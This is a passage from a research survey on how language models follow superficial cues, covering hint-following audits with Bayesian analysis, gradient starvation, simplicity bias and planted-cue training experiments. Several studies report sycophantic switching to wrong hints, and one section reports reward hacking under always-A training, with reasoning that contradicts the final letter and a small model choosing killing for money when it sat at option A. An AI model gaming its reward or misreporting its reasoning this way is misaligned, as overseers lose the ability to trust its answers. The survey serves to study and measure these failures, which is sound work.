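In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models rewrite questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer their own versions. The models averaged 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is within the margin of error of chance. These failures are hard to interpret because a model may have written a bad edit and then answered it correctly.

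### Searching for cues automatically

All of these tests require someone to suspect a cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates that step. A language model reads training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for an item. UNMASK keeps a pattern if it predicts a label in both of two separate parts of the data.

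UNMASK then checks whether a particular trained model uses these patterns. GPT-4o edits items to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and Qwen3-32B checks the edits. UNMASK compares the probability that the trained model gives to the label associated with the pattern before and after the edit. If removing the pattern lowers this probability reliably and by more than three percentage points, UNMASK concludes that the trained model uses the pattern.

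On MultiNLI, the search selected ten patterns, including the known cues of word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when this pattern was present, so someone auditing only the data would have marked it as one of the more dangerous cues.

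The researchers also tested BERT on 13 patterns found in two sets of film reviews, and its answers depended on none of them. They expected this because words of praise or dislike are the content of a review. An edit that keeps a review favorable presumably has to replace one favorable word with another, so the evidence for the right answer remains.

Of 100 accepted edits inspected, 94 kept the right answer. UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so it measures an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. It also can't find cues that are hard to express as a short program, such as topic or style.

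Someone still has to interpret the patterns that UNMASK's search finds. In the safety part of RewardBench2, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, the search found that apologetic refusals predicted the verdict every time. This may not be a superficial cue, since raters often have to decide whether the chatbot should refuse. The researchers ran only the search on these data and did not test whether any reward model used the patterns.

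### Inconsistency without a cue

Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to cues. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 easy questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three close variants with different names, wording or visual details. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get all four versions right on four tries each, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

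Sixteen right answers in a row is a demanding standard, because a model that slipped at random on 1% of its tries would meet it for only 85% of the groups (0.99¹⁶), even without using any cue. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, and the rest from questions it always got wrong. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Another 8% look more like cue-following, because the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of reading the changed detail. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower.

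Evidence that a model uses a particular cue therefore requires errors in the direction the cue predicts, like DeepSeek-V3.1's choices of the first summary. It also requires edits that change nothing else, but new text can introduce its own cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes new inference items written in the style of MultiNLI. A classifier trained only on MultiNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of them right, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself, so the new items had stronger cues. It still scored 41.9% on items written to be free of cues, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%.

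Testing one cue at a time can also miss cues that work together. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple mathematical model that adds up the evidence for each answer. It answers correctly when

*s*(content) + Σ *s*(cues pointing to the right answer) − Σ *s*(cues pointing to the wrong answer) > 0,

where *s* is the weight the model gives to each feature. Suppose the content has a weight of 3 and two cues have a weight of 2 each. Reversing either cue alone leaves 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the answer stays right and neither cue seems to matter. Reversing both gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model gets the item wrong. To discover this, a tester would have to suspect both cues and reverse them together.

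## Tests that add a hint to the prompt

Testers can avoid the problems of rewriting questions by adding a cue to the prompt instead. They ask the question as written, then ask it again with an extra sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option B." A hint can be good evidence about the answer, unlike the length of an option, so a model that switches to B isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### Counting the switches

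The rate at which a model agrees with wrong hints overstates the harm the hints do, because a model that ignores hints will still agree with some of them by chance. If it gets 54% of ten-option questions wrong and spreads its errors evenly, it will pick the hinted wrong option on 6% of the questions. This rate also includes questions on which the hint moved the model from one wrong answer to another.

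Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, therefore start from the questions that the model answered correctly without a hint. Their measure, which they call NC-MCAR, is harmful-cue following:

harmful-cue following = (right without the hint, and chose the hinted wrong option with it) / (right without the hint, and gave a valid answer with it)

The difference can be large. GPT-5.4 agreed with wrong hints 21.4% of the time, but its harmful-cue following was 10.1%. It got 46.0% of the questions right without a hint, so less than 5% of its answers with a hint were switches away from a right answer. The other times it agreed with a wrong hint were on questions it had also got wrong without one.

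Conversely, helpful-cue following is the share of questions the model got wrong without a hint that it gets right with a correct one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "unsupported yielding" and "rational updating", though it uses "rational updating" only for cases where the model receives relevant evidence.

### The source-hint audit

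Ravikiran and Vohra used 5,000 questions, 1,000 in each of five languages. The English questions came from MMLU-Pro, and the Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu questions came from a related benchmark. Four models answered every question in 11 versions, which produced 220,000 outputs. Seven versions had wrong hints, two had correct hints, one had no hint, and one had a filler sentence about the question coming from an evaluation set.

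For each question, the researchers picked one wrong option at random and used it in all seven wrong hints, so no source could look more persuasive than another just because its hint named a more tempting option.

The expert hint moved 41.1% of previously correct answers to the hinted option. The majority hint, "Most people who saw this question chose option X", moved 12.5%. The table shows how often each model followed harmful cues from each source.

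| Model | Expert | Majority | Another AI | Student | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% | 27.5% |

Every model followed the expert most often, but the order of the other sources varied. Qwen followed the student almost as often as the expert, even though the student's hint used the word "guessed". The other hints used "chose", so wording is less likely to explain a difference between the expert and the majority, but each source was still tested with only one sentence.

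Extra text alone doesn't explain the switches. Among valid answers, accuracy was 49.9% with the filler sentence, 30.0% with the wrong expert hint, 73.8% with the correct majority hint and 84.9% with the correct expert hint. The study doesn't report how often correct hints fixed wrong answers, but these figures set a minimum. Even if the models kept every answer they got right without a hint (49.2%), the correct expert hint must have fixed about two-thirds of the rest, and the correct majority hint at least 45%. Both hints therefore changed a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

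The overall rates also combine very different results by language. In English, harmful-cue following across the four sources ranged from 3.8% for Claude to 14.6% for Qwen. In Bengali, it ranged from 18.0% for GPT-5.4 to 35.7% for Gemma. Language may not be the cause, because the questions were not translations of one another and the Indian-language ones were harder for the models. Within English, the rate was 6.6% on questions that the other three models could all answer correctly and 27.8% on questions that none of them could.

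Ravikiran and Vohra asked models to answer with a single letter and disabled extended reasoning where they could. Their results therefore apply to quick answers, and the same models might follow hints less if they could work through the question before answering.

### Switching by chance

Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, as Kelly and colleagues found with repeated tries. Ravikiran and Vohra ran each prompt once and report no baseline rate for such switches. They could estimate one from the answers they already have by counting how often adding the filler sentence changed a right answer to the option that the wrong hints named.

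Other studies give an idea of how often answers change without a hint. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked three models the same questions about images twice, with no hint either time. On the second attempt, the models changed 2% to 3% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6% to 16% of their errors. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that commercial models generally changed their answers about as often when a question was repeated as when its options were reordered. The order-swapping tests described earlier therefore also need a baseline from repeating the question unchanged.

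Chance can't explain a rate of 41.1%, especially since a random switch would have to land on one particular wrong option. Chance could explain Claude's 1.3% rate for hints from another AI, though.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a conversation in which the model has answered and the user then disagrees. For a baseline, they delete the user's disagreement but still ask the model to answer again. They measure the effect of the disagreement by subtracting how often the model changes its answer in the baseline from how often it does so when the user disagrees.

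One test used 240 short moral stories in which the model has to call an action wrong or acceptable. When the user gave a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 switched its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control. The effect was 91.7 points on the ten stories where its earlier verdicts had been divided, and 17.5 points where all 21 had agreed. The same model will therefore look easier to sway on a test with more close questions.

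The wording of the disagreement also matters. The same opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's switching by 38.1 points, but a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, raising switching by 21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the opinion.

### When a hint is good evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence, such as a hint, should change a belief. Suppose a model gives A a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance, and a source that is right 90% of the time names B. If B is right, the probability of this hint is 0.9. If A is right, it is 0.1. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the hint gives:

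- B: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- A: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

B is now six times as likely as A, so the model should switch.

If the source is right only 20% of the time, the products are 0.08 for B and 0.48 for A, so A becomes six times as likely as B. With two options, a source that is usually wrong gives evidence against the option it names.

With ten options, the same source is mild evidence for B, because guessing would be right only 10% of the time. If the source spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, it names B with probability 0.2 when B is right and 0.8/9, or about 0.09, when another option is. The hint therefore multiplies the odds on B (the probability that B is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) by 2.25. For a source that is right with probability *r*, on a question with *k* options, the multiplier is

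*r*(*k* − 1) / (1 − *r*).

| Source is right | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 90% of the time | 9 | 27 | 81 |

A multiplier above 1 doesn't always justify a switch, since the model may have good reasons for its first answer. Let *p* be its confidence in that answer, and suppose it divides the remaining 1 − *p* evenly among the other options. After the hint, the hinted option is more likely than the first answer if

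[*r*(*k* − 1) / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *p*) / (*k* − 1)] > *p*.

The *k* − 1 terms cancel, leaving *r* > *p*. The model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses this rule for two-option questions.

By this rule, a source that is right 20% of the time should almost never change an answer, and one that is right 90% of the time should change any answer in which the model's confidence is below 90%. The models in the audit got only about half of the questions right without hints, so many of their answers warranted less than 90% confidence. The researchers knew that the hinted option was wrong, but the models had not been told.

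### Does the source's reliability matter?

Three of the wrong hints in the audit stated how often the source was right. The table shows harmful-cue following for each.

| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma followed the largest number of wrong hints from the 90% source, but its pattern is close to what Bayes' rule implies. It nearly always ignored the worst source and often deferred to the best one. Qwen switched its answer on about 27% of the questions regardless of the source's percentage. That rate may have been right for the 90% source, but if so, Qwen should have followed the 20% source less often.

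This insensitivity is better evidence of mere association than switching is. A model that weighs evidence and a model that favors any option the prompt mentions will both switch sometimes, but only the first should switch less when the source is poor. However, Qwen followed the expert twice as often as it followed another AI, so it seems to have responded to the kind of source but not to the percentage.

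GPT-5.4's rates hardly changed either, but they were low throughout. It followed the fewest wrong hints overall, but it got only 46% of the questions right by itself, so it may have been too reluctant to defer to the 90% source. To settle this, we would need to know how confident it was in each answer. *BASIL* (2025) shows one way to find out, by asking the model for its probabilities before and after it sees new information and comparing the change with Bayes' rule.

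Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, repeated the reliability test on two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The hint was the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The models followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user named one wrong option and a more trustworthy source named another, models that switched usually chose the source's option. It made little difference whether the prompt said the user or only a private grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that following a user's hint is part of a general tendency to update on information in the prompt, and they warn that reducing it may also make models ignore useful hints.

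But a model can be sensitive to reliability without weighing evidence, if it has learned that "90%" and "expert" tend to accompany right answers and treats them as stronger cues. Yang and Yeung's test is harder to pass using such cues, because they build each question from clues of known strength and so know how confident the model should be. The model should switch to the answer of a source that is right 75% of the time if its own answer deserves 70% confidence, but not if it deserves 80%. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made the correct decision 64% of the time before any special training. When the source was a senior expert whose audited accuracy was 50%, no better than chance on a two-option question, the model kept its answer only 44% of the time, apparently because the title influenced it more than the number.

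### Hints with reasoning switched on

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six older models on about 3,000 questions, with and without written reasoning. The table shows how often a wrong hint from a Stanford professor changed a previously correct answer to the hinted one.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
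| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

With reasoning, five of the six models followed harmful cues less, often by more than half, but Claude followed them more. The audit's rates might therefore also fall with reasoning switched on, but that isn't safe to assume for any particular model.

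Hints can also sway reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave wrong hints to 12 open reasoning models, and each model switched to the hinted option in between 20.2% and 44.6% of runs. These figures cover all questions, including those the models had got wrong without a hint, so they are not directly comparable with harmful-cue following. They also don't measure whether the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning. The most influential hint changed the answer in 54% of runs. It was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, which would be very strong evidence if true.

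The closest counterpart to the reliability test is *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026). The study used small models with reasoning enabled and ran most prompts 200 to 500 times, with and without a hint, to separate changes in an answer's probability from chance switching. The hints said that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the answer was X, and the hinted answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

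On average, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of choosing X by about 11 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 8 for Gemma 4 E2B. On a four-option question, Bayes' rule would give that much weight to a source that was right 79% of the time for Qwen's increase and 73% for Gemma's. The professor's opinion multiplied the odds by about 47 for Qwen and 31 for Gemma.

The average multiplier for each source stayed roughly constant whether the model started with a 10% or a 90% chance of choosing X, as Bayes' rule requires for a source of fixed reliability. Huang and Zhang found that models switch answers more often on close questions, but this doesn't show that a model is weighing evidence, because a constant push toward the hinted option would also change more answers when the model is undecided. The better test is whether the multiplier changes with the source's reliability.

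Guo and colleagues ran that test by telling the models that a predictor was right a certain percentage of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. At 25%, the hint carries no information, and at 0% it rules out the predicted option, X. Qwen chose X 49% of the time with no hint, 85% when the predictor was right 25% of the time, and 79% when it was never right. For Gemma, the figures were 49%, 72% and 73%. Yet both models chose X less often when they were told that a professor thought the answer was not X. They could use a direct statement against an option, but they didn't infer that a prediction from a source that is always wrong is also evidence against it.

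These models have only about 2 billion active parameters, and Guo and colleagues considered it too expensive to run so many repetitions on large ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) offers some evidence from larger models, comparing three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. Reasoning changed how much a source's presentation influenced the models, by an amount that varied between them. Whether reasoning was on or off, sources with impossible statistics were almost exactly as influential as sources with valid ones.

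## Experiments that train a model on a planted cue

When a model follows a hint, a tester usually can't find out where it learned to do so, because developers rarely publish their training data and there is too much of it to read in full. Some researchers therefore plant a cue themselves. They train a model on items in which the cue always or usually points to the right answer, then test it on conflict items, in which the cue points to a wrong one. Only this design lets the experimenter know exactly which association the training items contained.

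Suppose a model has to sort passages into two groups, X and Y. In the training set, every X passage contains computer code and is in Spanish, and every Y passage is English prose.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, group X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, group Y |

A model could get a perfect training score by telling code from prose or by telling Spanish from English. The test passages show which distinction it learned. If it puts Spanish prose in group X and English code in group Y, it learned to sort by language. The experimenter also needs a control, such as a second copy of the model trained on items without the planted link, because the model may have tended to sort this way before training.

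*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning. Researchers trained an agent, a program that acts step by step, to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. The reward had been correct every time during training, but an agent that went to the coin and one that went to the place would have earned the same reward.

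### Why training can favor the cue

A very small model shows how ordinary training can produce this result. The model chooses between two options using two inputs, the cue and the content. Each input is positive if it points to option 1 and negative if it points to option 2. The cue has size 3 and the content has size 1, as if the cue were in larger type. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability for option 1:

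1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Both weights start at zero. After each item, gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that makes the right answer more probable. If both inputs point to the right answer, the weights grow by these amounts:

- Cue weight: *η* × (1 − *p*) × 3
- Content weight: *η* × (1 − *p*) × 1

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer, and *η* sets the step size. In a confounded training set, the cue and the content agree on every item, so the cue's weight is always three times the content's. On a conflict item, the cue then contributes 3 × 3 = 9 units to the score for every 1 × 1 = 1 unit from the content, so the model picks the cued option.

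A larger input gains weight faster and also has more effect at any given weight, so its effect after training grows with the square of its size. A cue only 10% larger than the content would have 1.21 times the content's effect, enough to determine the model's answer on every conflict item. If the content were the larger input, the same training would produce a model that answered every conflict item from the content.

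Because of the factor 1 − *p*, learning also slows as the model becomes confident, whichever input made it confident. Suppose we stop training when the score for the right answer reaches 4, a probability of 98%. A model trained on the content alone would need a content weight of 4. With the cue present, the weights reach only 1.2 for the cue and 0.4 for the content, since 3 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 4.

| Test item | Score for the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
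|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with content | 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0 | 98% |
| Cue removed | 0.4 | 60% |
| Cue conflicts with content | 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2 | 4% |

This model still prefers the right answer when we remove the cue, though only narrowly, and it gets every conflict item wrong.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in neural networks. Once a network gets an item right using one feature, further training on that item does little to teach it other features. For a simplified network with two linked features, they proved that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a network to separate two groups of points with a curved boundary between them. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network used only the points' horizontal position.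 Longer training and several standard remedies didn't help.

### When the training data contain exceptions

If the training data include conflict items and the cue points to the right answer on a share *α* of the items, the cue's weight at first grows 3(2*α* − 1) times as fast as the content's, or 2.4 times as fast when *α* is 90%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for a simplified neural network early in training.

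The two-input model eventually recovers, because the exceptions keep raising the content's weight until the model gets them right. After enough training, it relies almost entirely on the content. A larger model can instead memorise the exceptions.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), with a model almost as simple as the one above. The content always gave the right answer, while the cue was ten times larger but right only 90% of the time. They added 298 inputs of random noise and trained the model on 1,000 items. It got every training item right, but scored below 40% on new items, where the cue was right only 10% of the time. It had used the noise to identify each of the hundred or so exceptions in the training set, which didn't help with new exceptions. Perfect training accuracy therefore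 doesn't show that a model has learned the content, even when the training set includes items where the cue is wrong.

Puli and colleagues trace the problem to a training objective that keeps rewarding extra confidence, and they propose objectives that favor equal confidence on all items. In their simple setting, a model that achieved exactly equal confidence would have to use only the content.

### Simplicity bias

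A feature in a real network has no single numerical size, and researchers more often describe features as simple or complex. They call a network's tendency to rely on simple features "simplicity bias". Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* with images made of two halves. Each image paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to give the answer, but the networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference.

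*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the same images and reports that networks generally do use the photographs if training treats their top-ranked components as the important features. The earlier networks may therefore have ignored the photographs because of how researchers trained them, not because of a fixed limit on what networks learn.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will switch from a simple cue to more complex content. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training answers. A description has to include the rule itself and a correction for whatever the rule gets wrong, so its total cost is

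*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training items, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per item needed to correct the rule's predictions. The cue has a low *L* and the content a low *D*. The content becomes the cheaper choice when *N* exceeds

(*L*_content − *L*_cue) / (*D*_cue − *D*_content).

If the content takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue but saves 0.1 bits per item, the switch comes at 10,000 items. If the cue is right on every item, it needs no corrections, so the content never saves enough bits to make up for its longer description, however much data there is.

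To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's color was a simple cue, and a set of watermarks was a complicated one. With more data, the networks switched from using the color to using the digit, but still more data could make them switch to the watermarks, which predicted the training answers better. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

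The theory also implies that a pretrained language model could switch to using the content with fewer examples than a new network would need. Earlier training on varied data may already have taught the model much of the content, which would make the content easier to use.

Details of training also affect which features a model learns and how quickly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights in response to its errors, on digit images with a planted pixel. Plain gradient descent did better than a newer optimizer called Muon when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned both features at once. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea of gradient starvation to transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. If training error is much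 more sensitive to the parts of a network that handle grammar than to those that handle meaning, grammar dominates each update and the network takes longer to learn meaning.

### Predicting which feature wins

In August 2026, researchers published the results of 1,326 contests between features of text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on confounded passages like the Spanish code and English prose above. In that example, the model learned to identify the language. The study covered 37 features, including emotional tone, capital letters, false claims, and a particular emoji. The researchers could combine these into 663 pairs, and they trained on each pair in both possible arrangements.

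For each contest, they measured how strongly the model followed one feature over the other on the two kinds of test passage. They then gave each feature a single strength score, *S*, such that

margin of feature 1 over feature 2 ≈ *S*₁ − *S*₂.

The scores work similarly to chess ratings. The researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the scores to the rest, and used them to predict the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly in 92.4% of pairs.

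Language and the replacement of letters with digits ("l34rn" for "learn") were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. One contest paired emotional passages containing falsehoods with calm, accurate ones. The trained model grouped a calm passage about underground engines causing the tides with the accurate passages, although every sentence in it was false.

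The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing the model. For probes, the scores predicted 96.5% of winners. A feature's strength for a probe depended closely on how much the feature changed the model's average internal activity, much as size determined the winner in the two-input example. The match was weaker for fine-tuning, where a single odd word or symbol could win despite having little effect on the average.

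In most of these contests, the prompt asked the model to choose between X and Y without explaining what the letters meant, so following the language was as reasonable as following the code. The results show which association a model tends to pick up, but not that it failed to understand the task.

The researchers also tried prompts that explained the task, such as telling the model to judge how many specific figures a passage contained and ignore everything else. Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model toward it in the large majority of cases, including most cases where that feature had been losing. Some of the strongest features did slightly worse when named. Naming had almost no effect on probes. On the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, naming a feature also worked quite well for features such as lying.

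Another remedy was to add one of the two kinds of conflict passage to the training data, labeled according to the intended feature. This fixed the model's answers on the remaining kind in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the other feature was stronger by a margin equivalent to odds of about 300,000 to 1.

A single score does not explain all the results. The model learned to label passages by mood when happy passages were confident and sad ones hesitant, but by confidence when that pairing was reversed. When two features had nearly equal strength, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label.

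The researchers rate their work as slightly less rigorous than an interim report from a research training program. AI agents ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, though they are about 80% confident in the overall picture. Their main worry is the quality of the passages, most of which a language model wrote.

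Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in small agents trained to reach an object of a particular shape and color in a maze. They then gave the agents mazes with two objects to choose between. They fitted one score to each object, and in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually affected the choice more than color did.

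Some agents were trained again on a different object. If the new object shared a feature with the old one, the agents learned much less about its other feature. An agent that already valued crosses, for example, would learn less about the color of a new cross. Brown and Young relate this to gradient starvation and based their model of the process partly on theories of animal conditioning. Reversing the order of the two rounds of training could greatly change an agent's final preferences, so the strength of a cue also depends on what the learner already knows.

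### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) planted a very simple cue by always putting the right answer at option A. They turned school math problems into 1,266 four-option questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same questions with the options shuffled. The training rewarded a correct final letter and the required format, but not good reasoning or agreement between the reasoning and the letter.

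On 135 new questions with shuffled options, many of the models trained this way chose A nearly every time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after shuffled training and 26% after always-A training, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The larger Qwen2.5 models were largely unaffected, keeping high accuracy and choosing A at low rates, possibly because they could already solve most of the problems. The training compares several of a model's answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, they earn about the same reward, so there is little to reinforce. But Llama 3.1-8B was also good at these problems, so ability alone can't explain the difference.

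The order of training may have made the models more likely to rely on the cue, because in the first two of the three stages they had to choose an answer before writing any reasoning. They gave only a letter in the first stage, a letter followed by reasoning in the second, and reasoning followed by a letter in the third. Mishra and colleagues don't report how much this order contributed, and the effect might be weaker in models trained to reason first throughout.

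### Right reasoning, wrong letter

Some of the models could still do the math. In one question, juice box A cost $4, B cost $5 more than A, and C cost $7 more than A, and the model had to find how much more C cost than B. The always-A version of Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out prices of $9 and $11 and a difference of $2, which was option D, but then answered option A, which was 3.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling, and they used two methods to measure how often it happened. A program compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one. Separately, the language model GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives decoupled answers as a share of all test questions, averaged over training runs. The columns marked "retrained" show the always-A models after 200 more training steps with shuffled options.

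| Model | Number check: shuffled | Number check: always A | Number check: retrained | Judge: shuffled | Judge: always A | Judge: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
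| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

Even a model that always chose A would get only about three-quarters of the questions wrong, so the judge's figure of 65.9% for Qwen2.5-3B would mean that the model solved nearly all the questions it answered incorrectly.

The number check gives a much lower figure of 19.3% for the same model, but it can miss a correct solution if the reasoning ends with some other number. The judge may overcount decoupling, since it reported it in 31.1% of answers from Gemma3-1B after ordinary shuffled training, compared with 5.7% for the number check. The true rates are uncertain, but both measures rose sharply for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. On these items, a wrong letter didn't mean the model couldn't solve the problem.

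### How far the position habit spread

The habit also affected questions unlike those in training. On 50 MMLU questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 77% of the time after always-A training, compared with 27% after shuffled training.

Mishra and colleagues then asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. They sampled 50 answers for each order of the options. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing.

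| Training | Killing is option A | Killing is option B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% |
| Shuffled options | 4% | 0% |
| Always A | 84% | 0% |
| Always A, then shuffled | 70% | 0% |

Swapping the options shows that the model had learned to prefer the position of an option rather than killing itself. In one answer, it chose killing, then called it "morally reprehensible" in its explanation. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-3B, which chose killing 26% of the time when killing was option A, and most of the larger models almost never did.

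Retraining with shuffled options worked unevenly. It nearly eliminated decoupling in Qwen2.5-3B, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and two Llama3.2-3B runs stayed above 70%. A developer who checked only the math questions could wrongly conclude that the habit was gone.

The tests outside math were very small. Fifty MMLU questions are enough to detect a change from 27% to 77% but not a modest one, and the question about killing is a single prompt. The 135 math questions are enough to establish a drop as large as Llama's, but its score of 31% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

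### A position that is right three-quarters of the time

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, planted a weaker position cue through fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions with the right answer at option C about 75% of the time, then tested it on questions with the right answers spread evenly across the options. Accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, 25% would be C. The model seems to have used the content when it could answer from that and the position when it could not, like the tie-breaking policy in the hundred-item example.

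A stronger cue harmed performance much more. The researchers used HotpotQA without answer options, and before each training question they put a passage that was related to the right answer but didn't state it. The trained model scored nearly 100% when new questions had such a passage and nearly 0% when the passage related to a wrong answer. With no added passage it scored 13%, while a model trained without these passages scored just over 60%. The model trained with them resembles Hans more closely than the always-A models do, because it could answer few questions without its cue.

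Zhang and colleagues used a training method called COCONUT, which gradually replaces written reasoning steps with internal values that nobody can read. They suggest that the method encourages shortcuts, because the share of errors that matched the planted wrong answer rose from 20% to nearly 100% once the replacement began. But by then the model had also trained on the cued items again, which could explain the rise instead. Comparing COCONUT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same items would help tell these explanations apart.

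### Choosing a tool because of a tag

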